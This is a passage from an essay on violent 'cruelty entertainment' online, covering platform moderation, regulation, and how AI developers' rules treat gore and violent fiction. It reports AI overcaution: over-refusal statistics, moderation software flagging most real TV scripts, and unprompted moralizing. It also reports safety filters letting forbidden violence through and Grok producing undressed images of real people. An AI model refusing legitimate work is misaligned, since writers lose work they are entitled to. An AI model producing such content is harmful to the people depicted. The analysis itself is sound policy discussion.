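YouTube's policy comes closer to the definition of cruelty entertainment because it considers whether violence is the focus of the video and whether the title shows an intent to shock. It is also the only one of the four policies that names staged animal rescues. But it requires educational context to appear in the video itself, which a witness filming a crime may not provide. Darnella Frazier's video of George Floyd's murder would have depended on YouTube's public interest exception.

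Meta's ban on "sadistic remarks" applies to comments that express pleasure in the suffering or humiliation of people or animals. It would cover a gleeful caption on a news clip but not the original report. It would miss a compilation posted without comment, and it exempts footage of self-defence, so people can still gloat over a robber whose victim fought back. TikTok's harassment rules cover some of that gloating, because they prohibit claims that people who have suffered a tragedy deserved it.

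A video without a caption is easier to judge alongside the rest of the account. CBS found an account where Instagram had put a warning over every post but one. A platform can conclude that an account like that exists to supply gore without working out the purpose of each video.

Platforms have milder rules for simulated cruelty. Meta limits graphic fictional images to adults, and TikTok doesn't recommend them. YouTube may restrict acted scenes of torture to adults, and it removes fictional violence only if viewers can't tell it is fictional or it breaks another rule. When a scene has no real victim, keeping it out of recommendations is usually enough, but an insult or threat to a real person is a reason to go further.

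Stricter rules seem to reduce supply. CBS searched Instagram and TikTok for the same thirty or so terms and found 116 accounts with 4.4 million followers on Instagram, and 40 accounts with 132,000 followers on TikTok. But Dodge and colleagues found that more of the Canadian teenagers had seen real violence on TikTok (42%) than on Instagram (31%). They may use TikTok more, and the survey included fights, which TikTok doesn't always remove. A search for gore accounts also doesn't measure what appears in an ordinary feed.

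### Mistakes in both directions

On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world found their feeds full of videos of real injuries and deaths. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025), even people who had chosen the strictest sensitive-content setting saw them. Some had millions of views. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* reports that Meta apologised for an error but didn't explain it.

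The student with 40 gore accounts noticed that day that some of his posts from months earlier had started spreading, and he estimated that he gained 200,000 followers. He thought Instagram had changed its algorithm and that his videos spread because they held people's attention best. If he was right, demotion had been keeping engagement ranking from promoting such videos, and it suddenly stopped working. Platforms should test for this kind of failure before they release a change, for example by checking how often trial accounts on the strictest setting see gore.

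Platforms also remove things they should keep. After gunmen attacked a Nigerian church in June 2022, Meta removed a video of the aftermath because it judged the hashtags sadistic. A majority of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, wanted the video restored. In a case about footage from an armed conflict, the board said Meta should have kept that footage up for adults behind a warning screen. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes how TikTok removed a fact-checker's advice on avoiding false claims about war in the Middle East. TikTok cited its rules on violent and criminal behaviour and rejected the charity's appeal.

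Some removed videos are evidence of crimes. In 2017, YouTube's software took down large numbers of videos that Syrians had posted to document the war there. In *"Video Unavailable"* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts that its reports had cited since 2007 and found that about 11% had disappeared, though it couldn't always tell who had removed them. When platforms remove footage of possible war crimes from public view, they should keep it in a secure archive for investigators, as Human Rights Watch recommended.

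Even very accurate software makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose people upload ten million videos in a day and 10,000 of them are cruelty entertainment. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag 9,000 videos correctly and 49,950 by mistake. If the platform removes everything flagged, more than five in six of the removals will be wrong. If it only stops recommending flagged videos until someone has checked them, most uploaders whose videos were wrongly flagged will lose part of their audience for a few hours.

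Platforms therefore need to be more certain before removing a video than before demoting it. TikTok (2025) said that automation took down over 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules, but this doesn't show how often the automation was right. Having people check every video would prevent some mistakes, but it would expose more moderators to footage that can harm them.

### What the law requires

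Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal material. Footage of a beating is usually legal to show, but the Act's wider duties towards children cover realistic depictions of serious violence against people or animals, whether or not the violence is real. Under codes that took effect in July 2025, platforms whose recommenders pose a risk to children should keep such material out of children's feeds or make it much less prominent.

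Ofcom, the regulator, has started enforcing the Act, but mostly against other kinds of material. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* reports that £450,000 of the total was for failing to keep children away from pornography on 4chan, a forum also known for gory videos. In another pornography case, Ofcom fined a provider an extra £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of two image board services* (2026), opened in March, concerns illegal content, but Ofcom has not named the provider.

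The European Union's Digital Services Act allows platforms to carry legal violent content, but requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to children and to mental health, if necessary by changing their recommenders. Platforms must also give reasons when they remove or demote a post, which helps people whose war footage disappears by mistake. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

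In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly hard to report illegal content. That December it issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, over the platform's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data. Only the obstruction bears much on cruelty entertainment, because outsiders need such data to check whether a platform demotes what it says it demotes.

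The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use a profile of the user. If Dan switched to it, pausing on videos of fights would no longer bring him more of them. But such a feed can still rank videos by overall popularity, so he might keep seeing fights because they hold other people's attention.

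## What generative models should do

Dan could also give up on the feed and ask a generative model for a scene of a street fight. Nobody would get hurt making it, and no stranger would come across it unless he posted it, so most of the reasons for demoting or removing footage don't apply. But the model would be making the scene for him, and its developer has to decide whether it should.

### The developers' rules

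OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, bars them from producing "extreme gore" except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts. The rule covers text and sound as well as pictures. Companies that build apps on these models can't switch it off, though OpenAI can.

The first version, from May 2024, was stricter. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes its rule that the assistant should not serve extreme gore, slurs or other material unfit for a professional setting. OpenAI added the exceptions in February 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* list no later change to the gore rule up to August 2026. A separate rule lets a model translate, summarise or classify violent text that the user supplies, such as a torture victim's statement that an investigator needs translated, provided the model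 adds nothing forbidden.

OpenAI's separate rules for users, the *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no separate ban on gore or animal cruelty for adults. They prohibit threats, harassment, sexual violence, and using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could pass for real. A model may therefore refuse an adult's request for a gory scene even though the request doesn't break the usage policies.

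Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned depictions of animal cruelty and graphic violence, and any gory content inspired by real violence. Read literally, that ruled out most serious war novels. The current version instead bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence, gore or animal cruelty, so a writer may now depict an atrocity without celebrating it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also lists refusing to engage with fiction among the faults of an over-cautious model.

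Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rule out sensational or gratuitous violence "whether real or fictional", though Google says it considers artistic and educational value. The 2025 version of xAI's acceptable use policy was much shorter and mostly required users to obey the law and not to harm people.

| Developer | Gore and torture | Animal cruelty | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No extreme gore unless the context makes it appropriate | No separate rule | Artistic contexts are an exception |
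| Anthropic | No promoting, trivialising or glorifying it | Same rule | Allowed if it doesn't glorify the violence |
| Google (Gemini app) | Nothing sensational or gratuitous | No gratuitous violence against animals | Same limits, but artistic value counts |
| xAI (2025) | No specific rule | No specific rule | Instructions published for Grok allowed dark and violent themes |

### Adult modes

OpenAI wrote in the *Model Spec* that it was exploring how to let people generate both erotica and gore "in age-appropriate contexts". In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for erotica. OpenAI delayed the mode twice and then shelved it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reports that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. In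 September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

An adult mode for gore would face one of the same obstacles, age checks that mistake minors for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's age check did this in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If that error rate held for all of them, 12 million minors a week would get the adult version.

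xAI added a "Spicy" setting to Grok's image and video generator in August 2025. Users later posted large numbers of Grok's images of real people undressed, including minors, on X, and TechSpot reports that some regions banned Grok. An age check could not have prevented this, because users who pass it can still put someone else's face in a picture.

Since December 2025, OpenAI's rules have required its models to refuse immersive violent role-play with users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 the company launched a version of ChatGPT for that age group with stricter limits on violence. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls this an admission that the company knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. That criticism may be fair for features that keep people talking longer than they want, but it is less convincing for violent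 fiction, because a limit that suits a thirteen-year-old would be patronizing to an adult novelist.

### Why context matters and why it is hard to judge

A description of soldiers drowning a prisoner could be for a novel, a history lesson, or someone who enjoys imagining the drowning. Most of these rules refer to context because the words might be identical in all three cases. But the model often has only a sentence or two of context, and users can falsely claim to be writing a novel.

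Anthropic's constitution suggests a way round this. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and choose the response that would be best for the whole group. Suppose a share p of the senders would misuse the result, each misuse does harm h, and everyone else gains b. If refusing is worth nothing either way, the model should comply when:

(1 − p)b > ph, which means p < b/(b + h)

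The table uses invented values.

| Request | b | h | Comply if misuse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture scene in prose | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Realistic clip of an invented woman being hurt | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| The same clip with a real neighbour's face | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The model can write the torture scene even if most people who request it are lying about their novels, but it should refuse the neighbour's clip even if nearly everyone who requests it means well.

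Making a changed version is often better than fulfilling the request in full or refusing it. Suppose a clip that cuts away before the injury keeps 80% of the benefit and only 20% of the harm. With the numbers for the invented woman, the model should make the full clip if fewer than about 6% of senders would misuse it, refuse if more than 50% would, and make the milder clip otherwise.

Deciding what counts as misuse is the hard part. If a man watches the clip alone, enjoys the woman's pain and does nothing else, Smart would set h at zero for him and Moore would not. The formula can't settle this disagreement, but it shows how much of the case for refusing depends on threats, deception and harm to real people, which both philosophers would count.

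### How often models get it wrong

A model can produce violence that its developer forbids, or refuse violence that its developer allows. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2, its discontinued video generator, gives figures for both mistakes. In tests in September 2025, the safety systems stopped 95.1% of forbidden violence and gore, and let through 97% of harmless requests in the same category. OpenAI chose the test prompts, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users ran into either mistake. Two months later, Ekō's teenage accounts could still generate videos of school shootings.

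Models without such filters do much worse. In 2023, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues gave an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 4,703 prompts from a public collection. Software classified about 43% of the images made from prompts in the violence category as inappropriate.

*OVERT*, a 2025 benchmark, tests image generators for unnecessary refusals, using 4,600 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 1,785 that really are. *OVERT* found that wrongful refusals were widespread across its nine categories. Text models seem to have improved a lot. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused well under 1% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it didn't give a separate figure for violent stories.

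The closest measurement for fiction comes from a 2024 study by Yaaseen Mahomed and colleagues, who ran television scripts through OpenAI's moderation software. It flagged about 69% of the real scripts from popular American shows and about 18% of the scripts that GPT models had written for the same shows. The software also checks for sex and hate, and a flag doesn't mean a model would refuse to write the script. Still, a company that blocked everything flagged would block most of the real scripts.

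Models also do not always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against those rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between companies. Most of the more than 100 rules it covered did not concern violence.

No developer appears to publish how often its models refuse to write legitimate violent fiction, though this wouldn't be hard to measure. Researchers could turn scenes from respected novels into requests, mix in requests for the same violence with no story around it, and ask novelists to judge the answers.

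### Five requests

Suppose a novelist writing about the Algerian War asks for a scene in which French paratroopers torture a prisoner. The model should agree and write it well. Henri Alleg's *La Question* (1958), his account of being tortured by paratroopers in Algiers, is hard to read because it is exact, and the French government banned it. A toned-down scene would make torture seem more bearable than it is. The model can leave out technical details that would work as instructions, since readers rarely need them.

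The best objection comes from another novelist, J. M. Coetzee, who argued in *Into the Dark Chamber* (1986) that writers who depict the torture chamber risk helping the state by spreading the fear and fascination it relies on. This gives a writer reason to think hard about how to write the scene, but it doesn't justify a software company deciding for her. If she is lying about having a novel, she gets cruel prose of a kind she could have found in any library.

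Suppose a user asks for a realistic clip of an anonymous woman being hurt and gives no story or purpose. A few seconds of video would show little except the suffering, so the clip would probably meet the definition of cruelty entertainment as soon as it was made. Someone could also post it as real, and the insult to women that Patridge and Jurasz describe would apply if they posted it for fun. A model should decline to show the injury and offer a version that implies it, or ask what the scene is for.

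A film-maker could reasonably object to a rule against generating scenes of cruelty. Studios have staged such scenes for a century, and generating one spares an actress a day of pretending to be beaten. The rule also mostly hurts directors who can't afford a studio. Developers could meet much of this objection by giving fuller access to people who identify themselves and accept a permanent label on the result. The rule would still have the drawback of excluding some honest amateurs.

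If the user asks for the same clip with a named woman, such as his neighbour or former girlfriend, the model should refuse, whatever reason he gives. She hasn't agreed, the clip would work as a threat, and an "AI-generated" label wouldn't make it much less frightening. An invented face would work just as well for almost any honest purpose.

Requests for writing are harder to judge. A woman whose father beat her may want a story in which somebody beats him, and she may want to use his name. Writing it may help her, and she has no plan to send it to him, so refusing would do little to protect him. It seems better for the model to write the story, perhaps suggesting a different name, unless she mentions sending it or hurting him. Public figures raise a similar problem, because political satire is often cruel. A cartoon of a dictator being kicked is part of an old tradition, but a realistic video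 of it could start a riot if people believed it.

In a role-play that consists only of torment, the user might play a captor and the model his prisoner, with each turn a little worse than the last. The model needs to consider the whole conversation, because each message judged separately looks like a small change from what it has already accepted. People who play tabletop horror games often use an "X-card", which any player can tap to drop a scene, but a model has no equivalent unless its developer provides one.

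The model could first try to turn the torment into a story, for instance by letting the prisoner escape or having someone find the room. If the user removes everything but the pain, a general-purpose assistant can reasonably stop. Anthropic's ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models clearly covers insulting Claude itself, but it is less clear whether the ban covers cruelty towards a character Claude plays.

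Many adults will object if a model stops writing a scene of cruelty to a fictional prisoner. The user is alone, no real person is hurt, and research on violent games has found small effects at most, so refusing looks like enforcing a taste. A developer can answer that a human co-author would also be free to refuse. But a co-author doesn't serve a billion people, and if the few companies with good models all refuse, the effect begins to resemble a ban. A service for verified adults could defensibly continue the scene.

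**An animal-cruelty video described as a joke.** The right response depends largely on what the user wants the model to do. If he uploads real footage of a man kicking a dog and asks for a funny caption, the model should decline because the caption would turn the dog's suffering into entertainment, though it could help him report the video. If he wants a new cartoon in which a mouse flattens a cat with a frying pan, the model should make it. A realistic generated video of someone putting a kitten in an oven is closer to the first case, because it isn't slapstick and viewers couldn't easily tell that no kitten was harmed.

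One objection is that a model that refuses to generate a video of cruelty to a kitten will still supply recipes for lamb, even though farming and slaughter make real animals suffer and a generated kitten feels nothing. The usual reply is that people who eat lamb don't enjoy the lamb's pain. That is a real difference in attitude, but the lamb suffers just as much. The comparison gives developers a reason to worry more about farm animals, but it doesn't make the kitten video funnier or less likely to be mistaken for real footage.

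### How to answer without preaching

OpenAI now trains its models to aim for the most helpful safe answer instead of choosing between compliance and refusal. Its researchers wrote in 2025 that they score each answer for helpfulness and for safety, then multiply the two scores. As an invented example, suppose a full, gloating torture scene scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a restrained one 0.8 and 0.9, and a refusal 0.2 and 1. The products are 0.3, 0.72 and 0.2, so training would favour the restrained scene. The result depends on what the developer counts as unsafe.

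A scene can be restrained by cutting detail or by cutting relish for the cruelty. Alleg's book is full of detail but has no relish, while a single sentence can gloat without describing anything. OpenAI's rule about extreme gore mainly limits detail, and Anthropic's rule about glorifying violence mainly limits relish. For fiction, cutting the relish usually makes better sense, though a story told by a sadist may need some relish as well as detail. If the model holds back, it should tell the user, because a writer who takes a deliberately weak scene for the model's best has been misled.

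Asking whose point of view the scene takes, or what the reader should know by the end, is more useful than asking "why do you want this?" Asking why accomplishes little, because it makes honest people feel accused and liars have an answer ready. Someone writing a novel can easily answer questions about the scene, and the answers will improve it.

When a model declines, it should do so in a sentence or two and name anything close that it can do. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses to test how people react to different refusals. Giving general information without the dangerous specifics cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motive had little effect on these reactions. Most of the requests were for information, not fiction, so people might react differently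 when a model refuses to write a violent scene.

People complain most often about models moralizing. A user who asks for a murder scene and gets a paragraph on the seriousness of violence learns nothing, because he already knew murder was wrong. The lecture also rests on an assumption about him that is usually false. And a company that trained its model on thousands of violent novels has little standing to criticize someone for wanting to write one.

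A model that knows only Dan's request should wait for better evidence before making such remarks, for example that he can't sleep, wants to stop, or has started to think about a real person. Then it should ask about that directly, so that its concern responds to something he said and isn't a lecture it would give anyone. It should drop the subject if he says he is fine and nobody is in danger. Defenders of such remarks can say that a good friend would speak up if Dan said he spent every evening inventing tortures, and wouldn't just hand him another one. This is a fair point about friends, but they know him and can tell when something is wrong.

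### A private and endless supply

Someone with a taste for cruelty has always had to rely on what other people were willing to make. Films end, and an artist who draws torture scenes to order may get bored or disgusted. A generative model can make a scene for one person, with the victim he prefers, and change it as often as he likes. Nobody else has to see it, so nobody shows disapproval.

It isn't clear how many people want cruel entertainment from generative models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that games and role-play made up only 0.4% of messages. That was still around ten million of the roughly 2.5 billion messages sent each day at the time, though most of them probably involved no cruelty. The figure leaves out services built for role-play. No published study seems to have followed people who use a model for cruel entertainment, so we can only guess whether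 it increases their desire for cruelty or safely reduces it.

There is more reason to worry about how a model keeps a conversation going. A feed can only offer another clip from its collection, but a model can adjust the next scene to whatever made the user hesitate in the last one. In the model of the guest and the crisps, this would make the guest want more of the material without making it worth more to him. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it aims to benefit users and not to maximise time spent for its own sake. In March 2026 it also reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers.

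For cruel material, developers should go further. A model that has written one torture scene shouldn't offer a worse one unless the user asks. It shouldn't save his taste for such scenes to memory and bring it up next week. Developers shouldn't reward it in training for making these conversations longer. These limits only stop the model from doing what the recommender did to Dan, and an adult can still get a story he asks for.

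A developer's filters and policies don't reach people who run a model on their own computers. Someone refused by ChatGPT can often find a downloadable model that will comply. This weakens the case for refusing private fiction, since the refusal achieves little and still inconveniences honest writers. It does much less to weaken the case for refusing to make a cruel clip of a real neighbour, because many people who would make one on impulse won't bother to install software first.

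A company can see users' conversations with its commercial model, even though other people can't. Anthropic, for instance, uses automated detection to enforce its policy and can suspend accounts. If companies searched private fiction for signs of dangerous people, nearly everyone they flagged would be harmless, as with police monitoring of visitors to gore sites. Staff should read such conversations only when there is a sign of a real victim, such as a neighbour's name and address.
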